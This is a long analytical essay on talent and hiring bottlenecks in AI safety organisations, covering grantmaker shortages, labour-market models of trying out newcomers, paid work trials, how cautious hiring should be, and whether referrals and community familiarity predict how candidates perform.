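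The grantmakers who replied agreed only in part. A manager of the EA Meta Fund, which supported projects to strengthen the movement, said the fund had received fewer applications than expected and could have spent more time on each. It had funded about a quarter of them, and about half were clearly not good enough. The manager often looked further into the remaining quarter but did not change their mind. A year later the fund was still getting only about 12 applications per round. The manager thought people with ideas needed mentoring and encouragement more than the fund needed judges.

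A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy said the easy grants had already been made. The remaining projects often had a vague plan, an inexperienced team or a confusing case, so each took more work to assess and improve. Another commenter thought extra grantmaking staff would help less than Alfrink expected, because they would still have to consult a few busy experts about ambitious AI projects. Someone else pointed out that venture capitalists invest without being leading experts in a company's field, partly by judging how strong its founders are.

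In May 2026, a team leader at Coefficient Giving made an argument similar to Alfrink's in a job advertisement, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. It says that dozens of donors hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety within several years, but that very few people can find and assess projects for them. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Without that hire, the money would usually be delayed by a year.

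One commenter doubted that judging grants had to be so difficult. The commenter had sometimes worked for another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people for a month or two to investigate applications. These temporary investigators direct millions of dollars. The commenter named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. Coefficient Giving's team leader replied that an organisation may do good work but be a worse use of the next dollar than the alternatives, or that nobody may have had time to investigate it yet. The new staff would also spend much of their time planning new organisations and finding founders for them, which is slower than answering applications.

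Another commenter estimated that AI safety had about 1,400 full-time workers and 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers for each grantmaker. To the commenter, this didn't seem like too many to assess, since 28 people make up roughly three organisations of average size. A second Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the relevant number was how many people could be working in AI safety if someone funded them. Nobody knows that number, so the ratio doesn't show whether there are enough grantmakers. The replies from Coefficient Giving suggest that its standards and its lack of staff both delay funding, as Alfrink had guessed in 2019.

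Coefficient Giving has hired several grantmakers straight from university who were soon directing large sums. But it says it can take only a limited number of early-career people before it needs more managers. So even an organisation whose main problem is a shortage of people to do the vetting can't solve it just by hiring more of its applicants.

### Why employers prefer someone else to test newcomers

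*Superstars and Mediocrities*, by the economist Marko Terviö (2009), gives a general reason why employers try too few newcomers. In its model, nobody can tell how talented someone is until they do the job, and then every employer in the industry knows.

Suppose a newcomer is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 a year to an employer, so the average is 50. The first year of work reveals the true figure, and the person can then stay for up to nine more years. After that first year, an employer with one post can replace anyone who falls below some standard with another newcomer. The table shows how much the post produces per year in the long run.

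| Standard for staying after the first year | Newcomers who meet it | Average value per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 50 |
| 50 | 50% | 70 |
| 76 | 24% | 76 |
| 90 | 10% | 71 |

The best standard is 76. It means letting go of many people who are better than the average newcomer, because each holds a job that could go to someone who might turn out to be excellent.

Competing employers will not keep to that standard. If a newcomer turns out to be worth 90, rivals will offer up to 40 more than a newcomer's pay, because even then the person is as good a deal as a newcomer worth 50. The employer that paid for the first year must match the offer or lose the worker, so it gains nothing from the discovery. It therefore considers only the coming year when it hires. A known worker worth 60 who asks for 9 more than a newcomer is the better deal and gets the job. Workers worth between 50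 and 76 keep working, and fewer newcomers get a chance.

Newcomers could solve the problem by promising to stay for years at a fixed wage, or by accepting very low pay in the first year for the chance to prove themselves. Terviö assumes that they can't make binding promises and can't afford to pay for their own trial. Some who could afford lower pay may still avoid it. Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu (2025), in *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets*, surveyed new freelancers and found that they were unsure of their own ability and expected employers to take a low price as a sign of poor work.

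*The Survival of Mediocre Superstars in the Labor Market* (Peeters, Szymanski and Terviö, 2022) later looked for this effect in four decades of data on football managers, whose results everyone can see. It found that more than a fifth of the experienced managers clubs hired were worse than the average recent newcomer. About 40% fell below the standard that would have maximised average ability in the long run. Replacing that 40% with newcomers would have raised average ability by a modest 0.1 standard deviations.

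### What happened when an economist hired novices at random

In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (2014), the economist Amanda Pallais tested what happens when somebody else pays for the trial. She hired 952 randomly chosen workers on an online marketplace to do data entry, then posted public evaluations of their work. Some evaluations were brief, as is usual on the site, and others were more detailed.

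The workers she hired did substantially better at finding later jobs than similar workers she had not hired. She chose them at random, so greater initial ability can't explain the difference. But a job can also teach skills or give someone confidence, so this comparison alone doesn't show that information made the difference. The evaluations are better evidence, because workers with detailed evaluations also did substantially better afterwards than workers with brief ones, although both groups had done the same kind of job. The extra benefit probably came from what other employers could read about them.

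Pallais estimated that, under plausible assumptions, the experiment's benefits to the whole market exceeded its cost. No ordinary employer would have had reason to run it, because most of the benefit went to the workers and to the employers who hired them next.

### Do AI safety employers have the same problem?

The employers in Terviö's model care only about their own profits. If an AI safety nonprofit trains someone who then leaves for another AI safety organisation, it has still helped its cause. It should therefore be more willing than an ordinary company to take a chance on newcomers.

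Some organisations in and around the field share what they learn about candidates. Open Philanthropy offered to introduce some of its strongest unsuccessful applicants to other employers after its 2018 hiring round, according to Muehlhauser. That year it also referred an operations candidate to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which hired them. An AI research centre at Berkeley gave its notes on the same candidate to another organisation where they were applying. More recently, the Astra fellowship accepted applicants' coding scores and references from MATS, so an applicant to both could skip a two-hour test.

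This kind of help requires almost nothing from an employer. Supervising a newcomer for months requires much more, and a manager whose own project falls behind doesn't get the time back when the newcomer later does well elsewhere. A shared mission makes the loss easier to accept, but a small team may still be unable to spare the time.

Information also spreads less freely in AI safety than on the online marketplace, where anyone could read Pallais's evaluations. Work-test scores and mentors' ratings usually stay with the organisation that collected them. An employer that discovers someone good may therefore keep them longer than Terviö's model predicts, which gives it more reason to try newcomers. But the next employer has to test the same applicants again, which means more work for both.

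Funders can pay for trials as Pallais did, and fellowships are the largest example. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that supports work on catastrophic risks, has also paid people to try AI safety research for about six months. A guest manager there said pay was typically about 70% of what the person could earn in industry, with more money to follow if they did well. The discount was meant to put off people who only wanted the money. It also makes the newcomer pay part of the trial's cost, a solution that Terviö's workers could not afford.

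However, employers are unwilling to try newcomers for reasons besides salary. If salary were the only reason, they would accept good people who offered to work for nothing, but one experienced professional in the 2026 interviews offered to volunteer and still found it hard to get in.

### Paid trials of one to two months

In an online discussion about whether AI safety lacks people, one commenter agreed that poor recruitment causes problems but doubted that money could easily fix them. Another replied by proposing that funders or employers pay applicants for trials of one to two months. This commenter argued that someone good at organising people could run the trials without being an expert researcher, because checking work is often easier than doing it. Working in the same place would also show whether applicants got on with the team.

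Open Philanthropy's experience in 2018 supports the proposed length. Muehlhauser reports that in most cases, the organisation didn't have a good idea of who suited the job until about two months into its three-month trial. He doubted that better tests could cut this to much less than four to six weeks. So a one-month trial might be too short for similar work, but it should be enough for jobs with clearer tasks.

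The cost was less encouraging. Open Philanthropy paid 12 people for three months and promised three more months' pay to those who did not get an offer. If all eight people it did not hire received that money, it spent 60 months' pay to make four hires, or 15 months' pay per hire.

Open Philanthropy had also tried to save staff time by running the 12 trials together and giving nearly everyone the same large project. This worked less well than it had hoped. Much of the work was new to the organisation, so it had no finished examples to show participants and had not made clear how it would judge them. Participants also found the programme more stressful than the organisers had expected. Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy would probably not run another trial of that size soon, and would instead try out far fewer people each year and adapt each trial to the person. This approach makes better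 use of each trial but takes more supervision per candidate.

Even a week-long trial can take a lot of staff attention. The Effective Altruism Foundation invited four finalists to a trial week and arranged for each to meet every member of staff. It found the week very useful, but some of the tasks were unclear, and it thought closer supervision would have caught this earlier. It considered letting future candidates choose between a one-week trial and a four-week one.

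Suppose a senior researcher can spare ten hours a week and each person on trial needs five. The researcher can take two people at a time, or 12 a year in two-month trials. An organisation with three such researchers could try 36 people a year if the researchers supervised no other juniors. Trials would be a much better way to choose among 20 plausible finalists than test scores, but they would use up the time that *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* identifies as scarce. Money could help only if it brought in more supervisors or reduced the time they needed to spend on each trial.

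Trials also can't identify everyone who will eventually do exceptional work. A participant in the same online discussion guessed that the best safety researchers have historically taken about five years, perhaps ten, to become recognisable. A two-month trial can show whether someone is useful now, which is what most employers need to know, but it may miss someone who develops slowly.

Organizations may be able to try out new grantmakers with less supervision. A commenter on Coefficient Giving's advertisement suggested letting more people make small grants, or make grants part-time, and giving larger budgets to those who chose well. Senior staff would then review decisions instead of managing each person every week. However, the results of a grant can take years to appear.

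## Why leave a post empty rather than risk a bad hire?

An employer who can't run long trials has to decide on weaker evidence and risks choosing badly. In the 2026 interviews about getting into the field, seven experienced professionals described AI safety employers as cautious. Some employers were open that they would rather leave a post empty than hire the wrong person.

This preference makes sense if hiring a bad candidate hurts a team much more than rejecting a good one. Suppose a team of ten hires someone who turns out badly. A manager spends hours checking and redoing their work, colleagues get discouraged, and eventually somebody has to dismiss them. A careless hire could also damage the team's reputation or reveal confidential work. If the team instead rejects someone who would have been excellent, that person does excellent work elsewhere or leaves the field, and the team usually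 never finds out.

### What a bad hire costs a small team

The most detailed account by an employer comes from outside AI safety. In 2013, GiveWell, a nonprofit that evaluates charities, explained in *We can't (simply) buy capacity* why it couldn't simply spend money to add staff. Some of the people it hired or tried out had taken more time to train, evaluate and manage than they saved. GiveWell also felt responsible for people who had quit a job or moved to join it. When one of them was a poor fit, it explained why, looked for ways to improve the fit, and gave them time to find another job. All of this took up senior staff's time, though the good hires were eventually worth many times the effort.

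Interviews had not helped GiveWell much. Some of its outstanding employees had looked borderline as candidates, and some candidates who had looked exceptional were a poor fit. It had far less trouble finding people for bookkeeping and simple web development, where it knew what it needed and could easily judge the result.

In 2018, 80,000 Hours tried to explain why effective altruism organisations hired slowly even though they valued their staff highly. The median leader in its surveys would have given up several hundred thousand dollars in donations to keep a recent junior hire, and millions to keep a senior one. Yet the organisations had together hired only about 30 to 50 people in the previous year. *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on...* (2018) points out that the leaders were valuing people they had already found, trained and come to trust, whereas a future hire might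 not work out. Even in well-run projects, a substantial fraction of hires leave early and are a net loss, and one disgruntled employee can temporarily undo the work of several good ones.

Hiring probably takes too little staff time to explain why organizations leave posts empty. An 80,000 Hours staff member guessed in a comment that making one hire took about a month of senior staff time, which was worth roughly five months of a junior's time. That is about 14% of the value of a junior's first three years.

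Small organisations also have less room for error than large companies like Google. Michelle Hutchinson, who has hired for effective altruism organisations for more than ten years, writes in *Some surprising hiring practices I follow* (2025) that one mediocre early employee could determine whether a start-up succeeds.

All of this is testimony from managers, and nobody seems to have published figures on how often AI safety hires fail or what the consequences are. Employers have good reason not to discuss former staff in public. GiveWell, for example, gave little evidence for its claims because it did not want to describe individuals' performance.

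### When is hiring nobody the better choice?

Suppose a good hire would bring an employer a benefit of *B* and a bad one would do it harm of *L*. If a candidate's probability of success is *p*, hiring them is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, while leaving the post empty is worth zero. The employer should therefore hire only if *p* is greater than *L*/(*B* + *L*). If a bad hire does three times as much harm as a good one does good (*B* = 1 and *L* = 3), the candidate needs more than a 75% chance of success.

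Leaving a post empty may also do harm, for example if colleagues burn out or a grant expires. If that harm is *V*, the bar falls to (*L* − *V*)/(*B* + *L*), which is 50% when *V* is 1. This assumes that even a bad hire would prevent the harm. If a bad hire would also leave the work undone, the employer suffers both *L* and *V*, and the bar falls only to *L*/(*B* + *L* + *V*), or 60%.

These differences greatly change how many applicants are good enough. Suppose 400 people apply, the best fifth would be good hires, and the employer's selection score has a validity of 0.5. The table shows how many applicants would reach each bar on average.

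| Situation | Chance of success needed | Applicants who reach it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A good hire is worth 1 and a bad one costs 3 | 75% | about 1 |
| The vacancy also costs 1, and any hire would prevent that | 50% | 18 |
| The vacancy also costs 1, but a bad hire would not prevent it | 60% | 7 |
| Probation cuts the cost of a bad hire from 3 to 1 | 50% | 18 |
| The same, but a good hire is worth only 0.8 because the contract is temporary | 56% | 11 |
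| A good hire is worth 6 and a bad one costs 3 | 33% | 70 |

If the employer hires only when it is at least 75% confident that a candidate would do well, about four hiring rounds in ten would end without a hire. In those rounds, 80 of the 400 applicants would do well in the job, but the employer can't identify any of them with enough confidence.

Better assessment would help as much as more willingness to take risks. About 12 applicants would reach the 75% bar if the score's validity were 0.7, but practically none would if it were 0.3. A commenter on the 2026 interviews similarly argued that many of the people who hire for AI safety employers have no training in recruitment, don't know what a good candidate looks like, and become cautious as a result.

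### Probation and temporary contracts

A probation period lets employers take more risk in hiring because it limits how long a bad hire stays. Stephen Clare (2024), in *poppinfresh's Quick takes*, wondered whether he had been too cautious in hiring. He reasoned that the benefits of a great hire could grow very large, while an employer can eventually let a bad one go.

A commenter, Sarah Levin, replied to Clare that it depends on how long "eventually" is. At an organisation where her relative worked, bad hires had stayed for decades. Her own employer could dismiss people after two or three months, so it took chances on people who showed promise. One of its best employees had a history of disruptive arguments outside work, and Levin would not have hired that person if she couldn't have dismissed them quickly.

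Managers don't always use the option to dismiss a bad hire. In a comment under Gretta Duleba's *How to Hire a Team* (2026), which advises employers to be "relentlessly picky", the founder of a start-up described their first hire as a terrible mistake. The founder spent too long trying to fix the problem, fearing that such an early dismissal would hurt morale. The delay turned a small *L* in the rule into a large one. Duleba recommends telling new staff from the start how both sides will know whether the job is working out, and what will happen if it isn't.

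Temporary contracts make it easier to part ways, but they can deter good candidates, especially those who would have to leave a secure job or move to another country. Some employers told MATS they would like four-week trials, which could screen four to five times as many people, although participants would produce less research. Employers can set a much lower bar for a trial than for a permanent job, because a mistake wastes only a few weeks of pay and supervision.

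How cautious to be also depends on the job. Another commenter on Clare's post distinguished jobs in which a competent person achieves nearly as much as an outstanding one from jobs in which an outstanding person achieves far more. Caution suits the first kind, which might include payroll. The possible gain from a research lead who could open up a new area may justify a hire that will probably fail, as in the last row of the table.

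### Waiting for someone better

An employer who turns down today's best candidate can keep looking. Suppose a good hire is worth 1 and a bad one −3, and the employer believes that a few more months of searching have a 50% chance of finding someone who is 90% likely to succeed. That person would be worth 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so the chance of finding them is worth 0.3. If the delay does no harm, today's candidate must also be worth at least 0.3, which raises the required chance of success from 75% to 82.5%. If the delay loses the employer more than 0.3, the required chance falls below 75%.

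The employer's hopes may be unrealistic, though. If it advertises again, attracts another 400 similar applicants and uses the same score, there is only a 2% chance that any of them will look 90% likely to succeed, because the score is too imprecise to justify that much confidence in almost anyone. Waiting makes more sense if the employer will recruit somewhere new or learn more about its applicants.

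SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on managing AI risks, has chosen to look for candidates beyond those who answer advertisements. Its *Building a high talent density organization* (2026) argues that the best people for a job probably won't apply, so staff should seek them out and stay in touch with those not yet ready to change jobs. This could find better candidates than another advertisement would, but the post stays empty while staff search.

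### How cautious are employers in practice?

In *AMA* (Cotra, Hazell and colleagues, 2023), Open Philanthropy staff answered questions about more than 20 new posts, including some in AI safety. Eli Rose, who had helped with earlier hiring rounds, said that some had ended without a hire, and that in several others the team would have hired nobody if the best one to three candidates had been unavailable. Rose guessed that the bar had been somewhat too high. It was high partly because the teams were unsure of their strategy and wanted people with a wide range of skills who could adapt if it changed.

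Muehlhauser, who had run about four hiring rounds at Open Philanthropy, agreed that without the top few candidates it would have hired nobody or far fewer people. In a survey, however, leaders of effective altruism organisations gave a median estimate of $50,000 for the difference in value between their first and second choices for a junior post. That is small compared with the several hundred thousand dollars that leaders had put on a recent junior hire in 2018. If second choices are usually that close, an employer whose first choice declines should normally hire the second. But the survey covered a different group of organisations, and its respondents may have been thinking of rounds with two good finalists.

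Cotra and colleagues said the foundation's hiring process often took two to three months. One senior professional went through an eight-month process for a job managing a small team. It included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with the organisation's leaders, and a work trial. The candidate would have expected a less demanding process for a more senior job in another industry.

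Extra stages reduce the risk of a bad hire only if they produce new information that somebody uses. Another candidate spent weeks on applications and work tests, then found that the final interviewer didn't know their earlier work. A technology professional contrasted this with the best hiring processes they had seen at large technology companies, which made an offer to the first candidate who met every requirement.

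Some AI safety employers move faster. *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* (Draganov and Robertson, 2026) describes how Arcadia Impact, a London nonprofit, hired seven researchers to start at the same time. It paid 50 applicants about $200 each to write a research proposal in four hours, and graded the proposals without knowing who wrote them. The tests cost about $10,000, or roughly $1,400 per hire, not counting staff time. Draganov thought the tests and references alone would have measured research ability about as well as the full process, and that the interviews mainly helped to judge fit. The team was only a few months old when this was published, so it is too early to know how many of the seven were good choices.

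### What does an empty post cost?

If important decisions about AI are only a few years away, months spent hiring use up much of the time in which a new employee could help. Suppose a good hire produces 1 unit of value per month, while a bad hire reduces value by 12 units in total and is never replaced. A two-month search has a 70% chance of finding a good hire, and an eight-month search has an 80% chance. The table shows the average value of each search.

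| Time in which the work matters | Two-month search | Eight-month search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two years | 11.8 units | 10.4 units |
| Ten years | 79.0 units | 87.2 units |

Careful hiring works better if there are ten years left, but an employer who expects only two should accept more bad hires so that work can start sooner. Fast hiring does even better if the employer can replace people who fail, because it produces more bad hires to replace.

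Muehlhauser had led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance since about 2019, but he put off hiring because its strategy kept changing and he didn't want to hire people into jobs that might soon disappear. By 2022 he had so much to do that he hired anyway. In *AMA*, he called the delay a mistake and wished he had begun expanding the team by 2021 at the latest. Even after three hires, the team was constantly turning down opportunities for lack of time. His caution was partly for the employees' sake, so it differed from fear of choosing the wrong person, but it held back the work just as much. Another employer in effective altruism has said that they should have hired more people, more quickly, with a slightly lower bar and more readiness to part ways.

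A commenter on the 2026 interviews had worked in heavily regulated financial and professional services, where employers also have reason to fear mistakes. The commenter said people there mostly see failed hires as a normal part of business and worry more about leaving posts unfilled. Firms limit the damage by choosing staff through a consistent process and managing their performance afterwards. AI safety organisations could do both, although each failed hire would still do more harm to a small team.

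Another argument for caution is that some successful organisations grew slowly. GiveWell took about six years to reach ten staff and nine to reach 20, and one observer thinks this helped it work out what it was doing and keep its quality high. But this is one case, chosen because it succeeded, and GiveWell had no deadline. An employer who expects powerful AI within a few years can't grow that slowly.

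### Why take risks with grants but not with staff?

Some professionals in the 2026 interviews found the caution odd because the field accepts a lot of risk in grantmaking, where a donor may back an unproven idea that will probably fail.

A funder can fund dozens of projects because it needs only a few large successes and can let the failures end when their grants run out. A research group with three senior staff may hire one or two people a year, and if a hire fails, their colleagues have to deal with the consequences every day. The hire may also see confidential information that a grantee never would. So the same person could reasonably approve a grant with a 20% chance of success and refuse to hire someone with a 60% chance.

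Grantmakers may also be less daring than the comparison assumes. Alfrink's complaint in 2019 was that they favoured established organisations and safe bets.

### Is the caution good for the field?

An employer's caution may be prudent for the field, or it may protect only the employer or the hiring manager.

A manager may get a little credit for a good hire but a lot of blame for a bad one. If a good hire is worth 0.5 to the manager and a bad one −3, the manager will want an 86% chance of success, although the organisation would benefit from hiring anyone with more than a 75% chance. The field may benefit from an even lower bar, because someone who learns the work in one organisation can later help others. If that doubles the value of a good hire to 2, the field's bar is 60%. In the example with 400 applicants, seven would meet the field's bar, one would meet the organisation's and, in most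 hiring rounds, none would meet the manager's.

But a bad hire can also harm other organisations, for example by leaking dangerous research or discrediting the field with a government. Doubling the harm from a bad hire to 6 as well would bring the field's bar back up to 75%. Strict hiring is therefore easiest to defend for jobs that involve secrets, security or public influence, and harder for work that a colleague can check before anyone relies on it.

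Small organisations may also avoid risks that would be worth taking on average. Suppose ten nonprofits each consider a candidate with an 80% chance of success, where a good hire is worth 1 and a bad one loses 3. If all ten make the hire, they can expect eight successes and two failures, for a total gain of 2. But each has a one-in-five chance of a loss it might not survive, so all ten may decide to wait. A funder supporting all ten could change this by promising to pay for a replacement and extra management if a hire fails. The promise would cover only part of the loss, since money can't immediately restore a team's morale or give a manager back the lost months.

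Employers could also learn more about the good applicants they mistakenly reject. A commenter on Hutchinson's post pointed out that rejected applicants often go on to work at similar organisations, so an employer can track how they do and consider whether a different hiring process would have identified the best of them. AI safety is small enough that this would take little effort. This method would still miss people who gave up and left the field, and some who do well elsewhere might not have done well in the original job.

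## How much does it help to be known already?

An employer that fears a bad hire can lower the risk by choosing someone whose work it already knows. In its 23 interviews, MATS found that employers put the most trust in having worked with a candidate, or in a strong recommendation from a colleague with an established reputation. They valued either of these above qualifications, job interviews and even publications. They gave little weight to praise from a professor, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

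Suppose a fifth of the candidates for a job would be good hires. A professor calls all the good candidates outstanding, but also nine in ten of the others. After reading a letter from the professor with this praise, an employer should raise its estimate of the candidate's chance of being a good hire from 20% to only 22%. A research lead calls half of the good candidates outstanding and one in 20 of the others, so the same praise from the research lead should raise the estimate to 71%. That is close to the 75% that the cautious employer in the earlier example required.

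The employer can tell these two letters apart only if it knows how freely each writer praises people. So an excellent candidate whose research lead the employer doesn't know may gain no more from a letter than the professor's student does. The people MATS interviewed suggested having mentors fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow, covering qualities such as research taste, speed and independence. This would help fellows whose mentors are not well known, but not experienced professionals who have never done a fellowship.

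Research on university admissions supports the low opinion of professors' letters. NeoAcademic's *Do Recommendation Letters Actually Tell Us Anything Useful?* (2014) describes an analysis of many earlier studies in which letters only weakly predicted students' later results. A letter may depend more on the writer's personality than on the student's ability.

Hiring through contacts is common everywhere. *Referral Hire Presence* (Pieper et al.) cites estimates that organisations fill 30% to 50% of their openings through employee recommendations. One field-builder has guessed that 30% to 50% of paid jobs in and around AI safety never go through an open hiring round, counting volunteers who become staff and people who raise money for their own projects. Someone else put the share at over 80% for senior hires and about 20% for junior ones. Both were giving impressions, and nobody seems to have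 measured it.

### Do recommended people do better work?

The best evidence comes from experiments by Emily Glassberg Sands and Amanda Pallais, who also ran the earlier experiment with novice workers. J-PAL's *The Effect of Referrals in an Online Labor Market* summarises them. The two economists hired workers on an online marketplace, asked them to recommend others, and then hired both the people they recommended and a random sample of applicants whom nobody had recommended.

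Recommended workers were about 11 percentage points more likely to hand in their work on time, and 20 points more likely to stay in the job, than other workers with similar CVs. They also did better when a different firm offered both groups another job without any recommendations. So their recommenders knew something their CVs didn't show. The most informative recommendations came from workers who performed well themselves and were close to the person they recommended.

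Loyalty doesn't seem to explain the result. Some of the recommended workers knew that their recommender would see daily reports on their performance, and this had no detectable effect. But the tasks were routine, such as checking an airline's website every day and answering questions about it, and tested diligence much more than judgement.

Studies of ordinary companies find a smaller advantage. In nine large firms in trucking, call centres and technology, recommended workers were about as productive as others on most measures, although they had fewer accidents in trucking and produced more patents in technology. They were also much less likely to quit. *Do Informal Referrals Lead to Better Matches?* (Brown, Setren and Topa, 2016) found that recommended workers at an American corporation stayed longer too. They started on higher pay than other workers, but this advantage faded with time,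 perhaps because the employer learned how good everyone was.

A small AI safety organisation has good reason to want people who stay. But none of these studies covers research or strategy jobs in a field where many candidates know one another.

### The cost to people nobody knows

Hiring through contacts can make sense for each employer and still harm the job market as a whole. Bolte, Immorlica and Jackson (2020), in *The Role of Referrals in Immobility, Inequality, and Inefficiency in Labor Markets*, built a model in which people with and without connections are equally able on average. Each employee recommends one person, usually someone similar to themselves. The employer hires that person if they seem better than a typical applicant from the open pool, and otherwise hires from the pool.

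Suppose 100 people are looking for work and half of them would be good hires. Employees recommend 40 of them, and employers hire the 20 good ones and reject the other 20. The open pool then contains the 20 rejected people and 60 people nobody has assessed. Half of those 60 would be good hires, which is 30 of the 80 people in the pool, or 37.5%. An employer that can't tell who has already been rejected will put an unassessed applicant's chance of being good at 37.5%, when it is really 50%.

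Recommendations can also overlap, so employers learn about only 20 candidates from 40 recommendations if each person is named twice. Since people tend to know others like themselves, most recommendations go to the group that already has the jobs. Whole other groups may go unassessed, and employers miss the good candidates among them.

Bolte and colleagues suggest that job platforms show employers which applicants have already had a chance. In the example, this would restore the newcomers' chance to 50%. Such labels would be less fair in AI safety, where selection is so imprecise that many rejected applicants are about as good as those who got in. A label showing past rejections would count against them at every later employer.

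### References at MATS

Applicants to MATS can name up to two referees. MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* sorted the summer 2026 applicants by where their referees worked and compared how often mentors ranked them. MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* used the same categories for the winter 2026 fellows and compared the ratings out of ten that mentors gave them during the programme.

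| Where a referee worked | Applicants with one, summer 2026 | Ranked by mentors: with / without | Fellows with one, winter 2026 | Mentors' rating: with / without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI safety organisation | 250 | 19.6% / 7.2% | 32 | 7.65 / 7.31 |
| University, AI or machine learning | 772 | 11.3% / 7.1% | 40 | 7.18 / 7.67 |
| University, other science or engineering | 444 | 9.7% / 8.3% | 9 | 7.90 / 7.38 |
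| University, social science, humanities or policy | 223 | 10.3% / 8.4% | 10 | 7.44 / 7.44 |
| Government or policy organisation | 147 | 12.2% / 8.3% | 5 | 7.30 / 7.45 |
| AI industry | 324 | 10.2% / 8.3% | 21 | 7.19 / 7.52 |
| Other industry | 296 | 4.4% / 9.2% | 5 | 7.15 / 7.46 |

Applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation were almost three times as likely as those without one to impress a mentor enough to be ranked. Some of that gap arose because people who dropped out or failed early often had no referees on record. Among applicants with at least one referee on record, mentors still ranked 19.6% of those with an AI safety referee, compared with 8.9% of those without. But 140 of the 189 people whom mentors ranked had no referee at an AI safety organisation, so a contact in the field was far from essential.

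Among the 791 experimental-track applicants whose applications reached mentors, this was again the strongest predictor among the reference types, with a standardised coefficient of 0.26. On its own it had an AUC of 0.57, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. All the referee information combined had an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.68 for the composite score.

The connection with later performance was weaker. Fellows with an AI safety referee got ratings about a third of a point higher. In a sample of 59 fellows, reviewers' scores for the original applications explained 18.3% of the variation in ratings, and also accounting for whether a fellow had an AI safety referee didn't change that figure. The reviewers had scored applicants' motivation to work on AI safety, so they had probably already picked up whatever could be learned from where the referee worked. MATS warns against reading much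 into a result from one small cohort.

Even the third-of-a-point difference may not reflect better research, because two of the four marks behind each rating are for knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. People who already work in the field should do well on both. But the comparison covers only people who got in, so it may understate the value of a good reference, as it may for the coding test.

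The data also don't include what referees wrote or whether the mentors knew them, so we can't tell whether mentors learned something useful from a trusted colleague or simply preferred people already in the field.

Taking part in the field's programmes seems to help little by itself. In MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, the number of kinds of AI safety activity an applicant listed predicted whether mentors would rank them barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.53 (0.5 is chance). Agreement with MATS on which AI risks matter most was a better predictor, with an AUC of 0.65. Mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants in the fifth whose ordering of risks was closest to a reference ordering, compared with 3.8% in the fifth whose ordering was furthest from it. Applicants may score well on this question because they understand the risks or because they have picked up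 the field's usual opinions.

### Experienced professionals trying to get in

The 2026 interviews about getting into the field give the fullest account of what happens to people without such contacts. The interviewers spoke to 18 experienced professionals who were seriously trying to enter AI safety, and to seven people who lead organisations or match candidates with employers. The professionals had worked for an average of 15 years, in fields such as technology, government, law, health care and consulting. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs. Thirteen people called the move into AI safety the most complicated career change they had ever made.

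Most of the professionals came forward after the same interviewers published an article about how hard it was to enter operations and management jobs in AI safety. People with bad experiences had more reason to respond than people who had found work quickly. The interviewers were trying to enter the field themselves, and they did not separate interviewees who had succeeded from those still looking. Their counts of how many people raised a problem can't show how common it is.

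Some of the most useful evidence comes from the hiring side, because employers had less reason to complain about their own methods. Five interviewees on that side independently described questions that were meant to test candidates' values but mostly tested familiarity with the community. The questions checked which events candidates had attended, which programmes they had done and whether they used the right vocabulary. Three organisations said they had trouble judging credentials from outside the field. One employer asked a matchmaker to screen candidates for taste, judgement and a "unique online presence" without defining any of them.

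Nine candidates said they didn't know which signals mattered. One, with ten years in product development, was told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what kind of project would count. Another changed how they described their experience depending on whether an employer seemed to care more about commitment or competence. Four said suitable jobs were hard to find because advertisements used different job titles and terms from those in other industries.

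Seven of the professionals could no longer justify the effort. "There are gates and keys and locks that you don't understand," one said. Five had started their own projects, such as consultancies, and three were considering it.

Employers' beliefs about other professions can also be wrong. A commenter with more than 20 years in public health had heard from several people in AI safety that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound. The commenter replied that public health staff often have to act on new problems with too little information, and that this is much like the work AI safety organisations describe. Employers surveyed by MATS named government experience as something policy candidates lacked.

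Impressive experience doesn't prove ability either. One organisation found that candidates with excellent operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously suitable background did very well. This is a reason to test people's work before judging them by their old employers or their place in the community.

### Is shared context part of the job?

Employers may ask for knowledge of the field because the job requires it. A commenter who works at Open Philanthropy, speaking personally, pointed out that someone from finance might have excellent skills for grantmaking but would probably still need to know the field's competing strategies and where its money comes from, which can take a long time to learn.

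Many jobs need much less context. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, reports that several leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey thought a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give a talented person enough for jobs outside technical research. If BlueDot's 30-hour course is enough, an employer could hire someone with 15 years' experience and have them take it in their first week. Requiring the course before hiring makes sense mainly as a test of motivation, and BlueDot says employers do treat it as a strong sign of that.

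A hiring manager at a small AI governance group wanted candidates who took AI risk seriously and had thought about how soon powerful AI might arrive, but they didn't have to know terms like "takeoff speed" (how fast AI would improve once it reached a critical level) or the field's people and events. The manager thought AI safety groups had hired too many insiders, and deliberately looked more widely. Interviewers who screen candidates by asking about conferences would reject some people who meet this manager's requirements and accept others who have only learned the vocabulary.

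Whether candidates should share an organisation's views is more disputed for strategy jobs. In an online discussion of effective altruism organisations, one participant said that people with little context often had strong opinions about strategy that stopped making sense once they knew more. Another replied that challenging the organisation's assumptions was often what outsiders could contribute. Both may be describing the same behaviour. An organisation that hires only people who already agree with it avoids many tiring arguments, but it will be slower to find the mistakes its staff share. *Hiring non-EA Talent* makes the more practical objection that requiring familiarity with effective altruism shrinks a pool of candidates that is already too small.

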